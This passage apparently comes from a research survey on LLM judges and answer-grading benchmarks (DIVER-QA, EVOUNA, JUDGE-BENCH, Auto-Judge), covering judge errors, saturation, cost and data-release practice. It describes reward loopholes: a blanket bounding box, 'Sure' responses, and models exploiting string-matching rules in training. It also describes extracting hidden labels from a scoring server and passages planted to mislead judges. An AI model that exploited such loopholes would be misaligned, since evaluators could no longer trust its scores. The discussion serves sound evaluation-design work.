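$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{49}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often one grader gave $i$ points and the other gave $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen by chance. The two experts reached 0.76. Their grades were identical for 58% of the solutions and within one point for 85%.

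No model reached 0.70 with an ordinary prompt, even when given a reference proof and the marking scheme. Without these aids, the best result was 0.53. The next table covers four models that had both aids. Its last column shows the average difference between a model's grade and the human grade on a single attempt.

| Model | One attempt | Majority of 16 attempts | MABGrader | Average difference (points) |
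|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.63 | +1.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.57 | +1.73 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 | +2.24 |

Three of the four models gave grades that were far too high, probably because a proof with one planted error still reads like a correct proof. MABGrader, the paper's own method, reduces this problem for some models. The model first writes a justification for each possible grade from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly rates how fair these justifications are, and an algorithm directs most of the ratings to the grades that look promising or uncertain. Having to argue for a low grade may make the model look for errors it would otherwise overlook.

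Forty-eight solutions to six problems are too few to rank the models with confidence, and planted errors may differ from errors that models make on their own. Stronger models have since come out, so the gap between models and experts may now be smaller.

**Research reports.** Hwang and colleagues studied ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer-science questions that require long reports with citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each report on coverage of the expected points, relevance, whether claims had supporting citations, and whether the citations supported their claims. The report's score was the average of these four grades. Experts ranked the reports by overall quality. Gemini's scores agreed with the experts' rankings on 51.6% of pairs of reports, slightly below the 55.0% agreement between two experts. The table compares this result with three similar studies from Hwang and colleagues'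 survey.

| Benchmark | Agreement among people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 84% | 75% |

An agreement of 51.6% would be very poor for short factual answers, but here it may partly reflect differences in taste among the experts. The experts also gave an overall preference, while the judge averaged four specific measures, so the two can disagree even if all four scores are right. When Hwang and colleagues kept only the comparisons on which experts agreed, Kendall's tau between the judge's scores and the experts' rankings rose from 0.25 to 0.36 for single questions. They recommend using overall preferences to compare whole systems, and having experts label each measure separately to check whether the judge scores it correctly.

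### How judges go wrong

A judge may grade by its own knowledge instead of the reference. For example, Badshah and Sajjad asked which German foreign minister signed the Treaty of Versailles. The candidate answer named Hermann Müller, as the reference did, but Mistral 7B rejected it on the grounds that Müller was the chancellor and Gustav Stresemann had signed as foreign minister. In fact, Müller signed as foreign minister and became chancellor later. When Mistral 7B answered the question itself, it named a third person, Matthias Erzberger, so its knowledge on this point was not stable.

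Judges can also accept an answer that clearly contradicts the reference. For a question about when the Patriots last played the Dolphins, the reference answer was November 24, 2024, and the candidate answer was January 1, 2023. A judge accepted the candidate answer and explained that it matched the information provided. A rule against outside knowledge wouldn't have prevented this error, because the judge was given both dates.

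False additions are difficult for a different reason. Feng and colleagues' prompt instructs the judge to reject a correct answer if it comes with a false statement, but also forbids outside knowledge, so the judge can detect only additions that contradict the question or the reference. A judge that follows both rules would have to accept the earlier example "Athens, where the Games opened in July". The high accuracy on *DocScope* provides little evidence about such cases, because its candidate models had to end with a concise final answer.

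Judges can be too lenient or too strict with partly correct answers. Peng and colleagues give a simplified version of a real case in which an assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused but cited the rule by name. The requirement was to avoid quoting or paraphrasing the hidden instructions, so the human label was "no". The judge answered "yes" because the assistant had refused to reveal the key. In other errors, judges added conditions that the requirement didn't mention, such as a particular wording. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict in this way on coding logs but too lenient on research reports.

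A faulty reference answer can make even a perfectly consistent metric wrong. Pisupati and colleagues describe a data-science task in which an agent had to report average purchase prices. The benchmark's automatic check rejected the agent's answer of 400.75 because the reference was 400.7475035663338, although the task didn't specify how to round. The researchers responded by dropping tasks that two strong models usually failed. This removes many faulty references but also some tasks that are just hard.

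Finally, some responses earn acceptance without doing the task, as with the dummy model that always replied "Sure". The rules themselves can also contain a loophole. *DocScope* requires models to draw boxes around the evidence on a page, and a judge decides how many of the regions marked by people the boxes cover. The prompt gives full credit in most cases however large the boxes are. If $h$ regions are covered and the model drew $n$ boxes on the page, precision is

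$$P = \frac{\min(h, n)}{n}.$$

If a page has four marked regions and a model draws one box around the whole page, all four regions count as covered, so recall is 1. Precision is $\min(4,1)/1$, also 1. The model gets a perfect score without locating anything. Comparing the judge with people wouldn't expose this, because annotators who follow the same rule would give the same credit. Designers have to look for such loopholes separately, for instance by submitting empty, generic or oversized responses and checking that they fail.

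### Are the easy benchmarks saturated?

A benchmark is saturated when the leading metrics all score too well on it to be told apart, as has happened with *DocScope*'s short answers. Feng and colleagues also tested four of the judges on two harder tasks: checking whether a model's statements supported the facts that people had extracted from a page, and checking the boxes just described. The table shows each judge's kappa with the human majority and the alpha among the annotators.

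| Judge | Short answers | Facts | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.946 | 0.880 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.933 | 0.791 | 0.821 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 0.768 | 0.631 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.932 | 0.779 | 0.731 |
| *Alpha among annotators* | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The four judges differ by at most 0.014 on short answers but by up to 0.19 on boxes. RuVerBench shows a similar pattern. Nine judges score above 90 on research reports, all within 4.5 points of each other, but the same nine span almost 11 points on coding logs.

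Harder items aren't necessarily better, however. An alpha of 0.53 means that people often disagreed about the boxes, so part of the spread may depend on which annotators formed the majority. The most useful items are ones on which careful people agree with each other but model judges disagree with them. Proofs graded without a reference are a good example, since agreement among the experts was 0.76, while the best model's agreement with the human grades was only 0.53.

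One way to find such items is to label the answers on which strong judges disagree. Two judges that are each 97% accurate can disagree on at most 6% of answers, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain at most 180 that help to compare them. Finding errors that all the judges share still requires cases written for that purpose.

Language models can help to write these cases. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in correct proofs to fit a target grade, then criticise and revise the result. On a sample of 50, the intended grades had a weighted kappa of 0.78 with expert grades. But the machine-made proofs were easier to grade than the human-made ones, with judges' weighted kappa 0.07 higher. People still need to write some of the errors for a hard test and check the rest.

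A saturated benchmark is still useful as a minimum requirement. A new judge that scores 85% on *DocScope*'s short answers probably has a fault in its prompt or output format. Passing doesn't show that the judge is safe to use as a training reward, because a model in training will produce kinds of answers that the benchmark doesn't contain.

### Cheap metrics or strong judges?

Price is no longer a strong argument against LLM judges for short answers. The costs below are for 3,000 verdicts, the size of DIVER-QA, at the per-question prices Feng and colleagues paid in spring 2026.

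| Judge | Kappa on short answers | Cost of 3,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.932 | $12.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.933 | $11.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | $4.47 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.946 | $2.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.920 | $0.16 |

One human vote on each answer would cost about $240 at the 8 cents per label that Ke and colleagues paid. The most expensive judge costs 76 times as much as the cheapest and was at most one or two answers better out of 150, so paying for the strongest model makes little sense on this material.

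Cost matters more as the number of verdicts or the length of the text grows. Training can require millions of verdicts, and a million would cost about $4,100 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $54 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Checking facts with GPT-5.5 cost about eight times as much per question as checking answers. Putting several checks into one prompt saves money but can lower accuracy. For Qwen3.6-Plus, it cut the cost of fact-checking by 28% and lowered kappa from 0.880 to 0.827. On RuVerBench's coding logs, every model that Peng and colleagues tested got worse with four or five requirements per prompt, often by more than ten points.

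Reproducibility is a better argument for cheap metrics. String matching will give the same verdicts in ten years, while a company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. A judge's verdicts also depend on its prompt. When Peng and colleagues used a stricter prompt on a fifth of the coding logs, Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8 points and Kimi K2.6 lost 9.2. Researchers can keep a judge from changing or disappearing if they use one with downloadable weights and archive the exact version. Publishing the full prompt solves most of the prompt problem.

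Metrics that take little compute can also match human labels better than a model judge does when the task suits them. For the boxes in *DocScope*, simple measures of geometric overlap tracked the human labels better than GPT-5.4 did and about as well as Claude Opus 4.7. Only GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus did significantly better than the overlap measures. On DIVER-QA, NLI+lex was about as good as GPT-4o restricted to a one-digit output.

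String matching and LLM judges work well together, because string matching made only 11 false accepts among Badshah and Sajjad's 7,500 answers. It accepted 42% of Llama's answers to AmbigQA, so a researcher could accept those and send only the rest to a judge. *QAEval*, by Yue, Mao and colleagues, also combines rules with trained models to reduce the cost and prompt sensitivity of LLM judges. Accepting every string match would be a mistake in training, because a model can learn to exploit the matching rule.

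The 97% on *DocScope* and the 84.5% for NLI+lex on DIVER-QA come from different answers, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much better strong judges are than cheap metrics. Running the five *DocScope* judges on DIVER-QA's 3,000 answers would give a direct comparison for roughly $30, or somewhat more because the answers are longer.

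## What makes such a benchmark useful to other researchers?

Other researchers can use a benchmark only if they can get the data, and a more detailed release lets them learn more from it. DIVER-QA falls short on both. Balamurali and Cheng write that they release it as an open resource, but their paper gives no link to the data and no licence, and web searches don't turn up a public copy. Anyone who wants to run the *DocScope* judges on its 3,000 answers would have to ask them for the files.

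### What to release

The question, the reference answer, the candidate answer and the human label are enough to test a new metric. The other items in this table let researchers check the benchmark itself and extend it.

| Item | What it makes possible | In the DIVER-QA paper |
|---|---|---|
| Every annotator's vote | Separate results for unanimous and split answers | Agreement between pairs of annotators |
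| Question and model identifiers | Resampling by question, checks for overlap with training data | Number of questions per source |
| Exact model versions and prompts | Collecting comparable answers, repeating a judge's verdicts | Model names and the judges' output format |
| Guideline | Labelling new answers by the same rules | Two rules and a picture of the annotators' screen |
| Excluded questions, with reasons | Seeing what the results don't cover | None mentioned |
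| Every metric's score for every answer | Significance tests, other cutoffs | Summary figures only |
| Fixed tuning and test parts | Fair comparison of tuned metrics | Separate tuning data, no division of the 3,000 |

The paper's agreement figures show how many answers the annotators split on, but not which ones. With the individual votes, anyone could count how many of NLI+lex's errors contradict all three annotators, instead of estimating a range. The votes should carry anonymous annotator codes, so users can see whether one annotator was stricter than the others. Annotators should agree to publication beforehand, as they did for Yotkova and colleagues.

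A file of metric scores would answer two questions from earlier sections: why BERTScore and BLEURT have nearly identical results, and whether a mix-up in the files explains Llama-3.1-8B's useless verdicts. It would contain only 27,000 numbers, one for each of nine metrics on each of 3,000 answers.

A benchmark should record the exact version of each model because companies change their models. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the DIVER-QA paper doesn't specify which one it used. Wang and colleagues recorded more for EVOUNA, their benchmark of five models' answers. They name the exact OpenAI models behind GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-3.5, the randomness setting and the dates they collected the answers, April 15 to 17, 2023. They collected most of the ChatGPT-4 and Bing Chat answers from web pages that month, and acknowledge that model updates make full reproduction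 impossible. A release should therefore include the answers exactly as the model wrote them, alongside any cleaned version. Wang and colleagues removed Bing Chat's source citations and closing questions, but a metric in ordinary use would have to handle both.

Shortened answers can make a label impossible to check. One question in the EVOUNA paper is where the greasers live in *The Outsiders*, and the reference answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". The printed ChatGPT-4 answer is only "In the novel 'The Outsiders' by S.E. Hinton", which names no place, but it is labelled "correct". Wang and colleagues left out some details to save space, so a reader needs the full answer to check the label.

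If each researcher tunes on a different random portion of the labels, they test on different answers and can't compare results directly. CAP-Correctness avoids this with fixed tuning and test sets. Yotkova and colleagues suggest that future metrics could train on its labels, but it has no training set. A developer who trained on the test examples could no longer compare the result with anyone else's, so a release should specify which examples can be used for training.

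### EVOUNA's versions

A benchmark can change after publication, and its users may not notice. People accepted 73.1% of Bing Chat's TriviaQA answers in the August 2023 version of the EVOUNA paper and 89.6% in the October version. If both figures cover the same 1,938 questions, at least 320 labels changed. The earlier figure was probably wrong, because string matching accepted 81.6% of these answers in the October version and rarely accepts a wrong answer on this benchmark.

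The October version still gives inconsistent human scores for the five models. The scores appear in two tables, and all ten differ between the tables, by 0.8 to 10 points.

| Model and question set | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, TriviaQA | 89.6 | 85.2 |
| Bing Chat, Natural Questions | 79.9 | 78.2 |
| ChatGPT-4, Natural Questions | 78.8 | 80.3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 73.0 | 63.0 |

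The best model on Natural Questions is Bing Chat in the first table but ChatGPT-4 in the second, and ChatGPT-3.5 falls from third place to last. ChatGPT-3.5's 63.0 in the second table is the same score that the GPT-3.5 judge gave it, and its human score on TriviaQA there, 76.7, is the same as its string-matching score. These matches are more likely to be a copying mistake than a coincidence.

Two habits would prevent most of this confusion. The first is to number every release, keep the old files available and list each changed label with the reason. The second is to publish the script that calculates the paper's tables from the released labels. A model's score will then be the same in any two tables produced from the same file, and readers can rerun the script after a correction.

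Later users have added to the uncertainty by repackaging EVOUNA. AIMS's *EVOUNA*, a page in a measurement database at Stanford University, arranges the labels as a grid of five models by 5,162 questions, with a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each incorrect one. The grid helps researchers study which questions are hard, but testing a metric also requires the text of the answers. The grid's question count also matches neither the 5,610 questions Wang and colleagues started with nor the 4,958 they kept after exclusions. With permanent identifiers and a list of excluded questions, a user could find out where the 204 questions beyond those 4,958 came from.

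Another version turns EVOUNA into prompts for judges that follow a written rubric. In its first rows, each question appears twice, once with the stored reference as a response labelled "true" and once with a different response labelled "false". The prompt contains the question, the response and the rubric, but not the reference answer. The judge therefore has to decide whether the response is true, not whether it matches the reference, and some labels are wrong for that task. One question asks for the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament. The response labelled "true" is the stored reference, Mary Kom, a boxer who was nominated in 2016. The response labelled "false" is Rukmini Devi Arundale, who was nominated in 1952. A judge that graded these responses by the historical record would be marked wrong on both rows. EVOUNA's own labels are meant to follow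 the references even where those contain factual errors, so anyone who reuses the labels has to keep the reference column.

### Licences

A benchmark built from several question sets inherits the terms of each. CAP-Correctness has three sources, and Yotkova and colleagues found a different situation for each one:

- AI2 ARC has a Creative Commons share-alike licence (CC BY-SA 4.0), so anyone who distributes an adapted version must use the same or a compatible licence.
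- MMLU has the MIT licence, which asks for little more than keeping the copyright notice.
- OpenBookQA's repository has the Apache 2.0 licence, but its documentation doesn't make clear whether this covers the questions.

CAP-Correctness credits its sources and keeps each part under its original terms, so it has no single licence. The terms for the OpenBookQA rows remain unclear. A column giving each row's source and licence would let cautious users leave those rows out.

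EVOUNA's licensing looks simpler, because Wang and colleagues released everything under Apache 2.0 and say that both source sets have the same licence. The OpenBookQA case is a reason to check such statements, since a repository's licence may cover only its code.

DIVER-QA has five sources, so its authors would need to check five sets of terms. SQuAD, AdversarialQA and HotpotQA all use text from Wikipedia, which has a share-alike licence, so a release that included the passages would probably need one too. If the data has no stated licence, other researchers can't be sure they may republish it with corrections or new answers, even if the authors send it to them.

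### JUDGE-BENCH: 20 datasets in one format

Researchers who want to test a judge on many tasks have to deal with a different file format, scale and set of instructions for each dataset. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, converted 20 existing datasets to one format and called the result JUDGE-BENCH. It has over 70,000 labelled items, which cover translation, summaries, dialogue, reasoning, safety, grammar and several other tasks. (*JudgeBench*, without the hyphen, is an unrelated benchmark in which judges compare pairs of answers.)

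Each dataset's file contains its name, the address of the original, the properties that people judged, and instructions close to the ones they received. It also lists the items with the combined human judgment and, where the original creators published them, the individual judgments. Instructions for checking the format make it fairly easy to add a dataset. DIVER-QA would fit, with one property (whether the answer matches the reference answer) and three votes per answer. It would also fill a gap, because none of the 20 datasets has people compare a short answer with a reference answer.

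Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 language models as judges, mostly giving them the same instructions as the human annotators. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's rho for graded scores. They also estimated how well a single annotator agrees with the combined judgment, but only for the 11 of 20 datasets where individual judgments were available. Researchers can't make this estimate when a benchmark's creators publish only a majority or an average. The table gives some of GPT-4o's results.

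| Dataset | What people judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Single annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural cases | Which output follows an instruction | kappa | 0.84 | – |
| QAGS | Whether a summary fits its source | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Topical Chat | Two qualities of a dialogue reply | kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990 | Safety of a chatbot's reply | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Recipe-generation | Quality of a recipe | rho | 0.78 | 0.65 |
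| Switchboard | Plausibility of a reply in a phone call | rho | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The main finding is how much scores varied across tasks. GPT-4o averaged 0.28 on kappa and 0.50 on rho, but these averages predict little about any one task. No model was best on every task, and some open models came close to GPT-4o or beat it. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help consistently. Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that researchers should validate a judge on human labels for their own task before using it. The models date from 2024, so current judges would probably score higher, but the advice doesn't depend on the exact figures.

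Some of the low scores reflect missing verdicts rather than poor judgment. When a model gave no valid verdict, Bavaresco and colleagues substituted a random one. On a dataset of medical questions, models often refused or gave advice instead, which helps explain why every kappa for that dataset in the main results is close to 0. On DICES, the models did give verdicts, but they preferred "unsafe" or "unsure" to "safe". A user who only wants to know whether a judge can recognise unsafe replies would need the raw outputs to separate the effect of missing verdicts from the effect of this preference.

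Two other findings are harder to interpret because they compare results across different datasets. Models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts on graded scores, and more closely with people's judgments of human-written text than of machine-written text. But professionals supplied the translation ratings, for example, and translations may be harder to grade. Bavaresco and colleagues call their explanation for the first difference speculative. A cleaner test would have experts and non-experts label the same items.

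The size of the collection is also a little misleading, because about three quarters of the items come from four translation sets. A user who pooled all the items would mostly measure how well a judge grades translations. Bavaresco and colleagues avoid the worst of this by averaging over datasets.

### How benchmarks age

Public labels eventually become training data. BEM was trained on human labels that now also serve as a test, Yotkova and colleagues offer their labels for training, and the rubric version of EVOUNA is already formatted as prompts with answers. JUDGE-BENCH records whether an earlier study found signs that a dataset had leaked to commercial models, and it lists CoLA, a set of grammar judgments, as leaked.

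A modest amount of memorising is enough to distort a comparison. If a metric's true accuracy is $a$ and it has memorised the labels for a random share $m$ of the answers, its measured accuracy is

$$a + m(1-a).$$

With $a = 0.85$ and $m = 0.2$, this is 0.88. Those three extra points are more than NLI+lex's lead over GPT-4o on DIVER-QA.

Old answers also become less useful even if nobody trains on the labels, because newer models write differently. Three main methods can slow these effects, and they solve different problems.

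A hidden test set keeps some labels private. DIVER-QA could publish the labels for 500 questions and withhold those for the other 100, which have 500 answers. A metric that did much better on the public part would be suspect. But with 2,500 public answers, 500 hidden ones and an accuracy of about 85%, the gap would have to be about 3.4 points to be statistically significant, even if all the answers were independent. The memorising in the example above would probably go unnoticed. The hidden answers would also become outdated, just as the public ones would.

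Regularly adding new models' answers solves the second problem. If one new model answered DIVER-QA's 600 questions each year, collecting two votes on each answer, and a third where those two differed, would take about 1,220 votes. At the rates in an earlier section, that is under five hours of work, or about $100. The old answers should stay in the benchmark under their own version number, so that researchers can tell whether a metric got worse or the answers got harder to grade. Some new questions are needed too, because models may have memorised the old ones.

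An evaluation server can score submissions without publishing the labels, but users may be able to work them out from the scores. If the server reports exact accuracy on 500 answers, a user can change one verdict and see whether the score rises or falls by 0.2 percentage points, which reveals that label. About 500 submissions would reveal them all. Organisers can prevent this by limiting submissions and rounding the scores. They can also ask for the metric's code and run it themselves. The answers can then stay private too, unless the code sends them to a company's hosted model.

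### Auto-Judge: new answers every year

*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) combines all three approaches. Its benchmark tests judges on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and writes an answer that cites them. The researchers work with TREC, a yearly evaluation campaign run by the US standards institute NIST, and with a similar campaign called NTCIR. Both already collect answers from many research teams and pay people to assess them, which can easily cost tens of thousands of dollars at TREC.

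A cycle works like this:

1. The organisers of a TREC task publish topics, and teams submit their systems' answers.
2. The judges grade these answers before the human assessments are available, so no judge can have trained on them.
3. When the assessments are ready, an online service compares each judge's grades and its ranking of systems with them.
4. The organisers delay the release of the assessments, so that the service can go on testing new judges.

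Judges can produce three kinds of output: a list of facts that a good answer should contain, labels for individual answers or documents, and a ranking of systems. Developers can upload these as plain files or submit a program. Organisers can run a submitted program again the next year on new topics or with a newer language model. They can also run it on documents to which they have added passages designed to mislead a judge. An artificial set of five children's questions lets developers check that their code works before they submit it.

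The pilot data contain 15,995 answers from four tasks at TREC 2025. The data have a share-alike licence, and the terms of the original tasks also apply. People assessed only 16 to 30 topics per task, so the rankings of systems are less certain than readers might expect from the number of answers.

Farzi and colleagues compared two LLM judges with a simple baseline that combines keyword matching with a penalty for answers under 50 or over 500 words. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of systems matches the official one, measured by Kendall's tau. DRAGUN is about assessing the credibility of news, while RAG and RAGTIME ask for longer answers or reports with citations. Coverage is the share of expected facts that a report contains, and F1 combines coverage with how well citations support the text.

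| Judge | DRAGUN | RAG | RAGTIME, F1 | RAGTIME, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and length baseline | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The baseline has the highest tau on DRAGUN, which a test on RAG or RAGTIME alone would not have shown. But it scores lower than both models on a version of tau that gives more weight to the best systems (0.27, compared with 0.34 and 0.36), so its advantage is mostly in ordering the weaker systems.

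The RAGTIME columns illustrate circularity, one of the problems Auto-Judge is meant to expose. The official RAGTIME scores come from an automatic grader that runs on Llama 3.3 70B, so these columns measure agreement with another language model more than with people. Farzi and colleagues suggest this is why the Llama judge beats the Qwen judge there. The evidence is weak, since the Qwen judge is slightly ahead on both measures if we use the ordinary correlation between scores instead of tau. Either way, a high tau on RAGTIME can't show that a judge agrees with human readers.

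Farzi and colleagues also reused the official grader's prompt for checking citations, with Llama 3.1 in place of Llama 3.3. The resulting ranking had a tau of only 0.47 with the official one. They attribute the difference to the model version and to how they combined the verdicts into a score. A release that gave the prompt but left out either detail would not have been enough to reproduce the ranking.

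The organisers also list self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model family, as a problem to study, but the baseline experiments don't test for it. To test for it, researchers would run the same judge program with several language models and check whether each one favours systems built on its own family. Outsiders can't do this yet because the released data don't name the teams or their systems. The organisers could keep the teams anonymous and still name the language model behind each system once a cycle is over.
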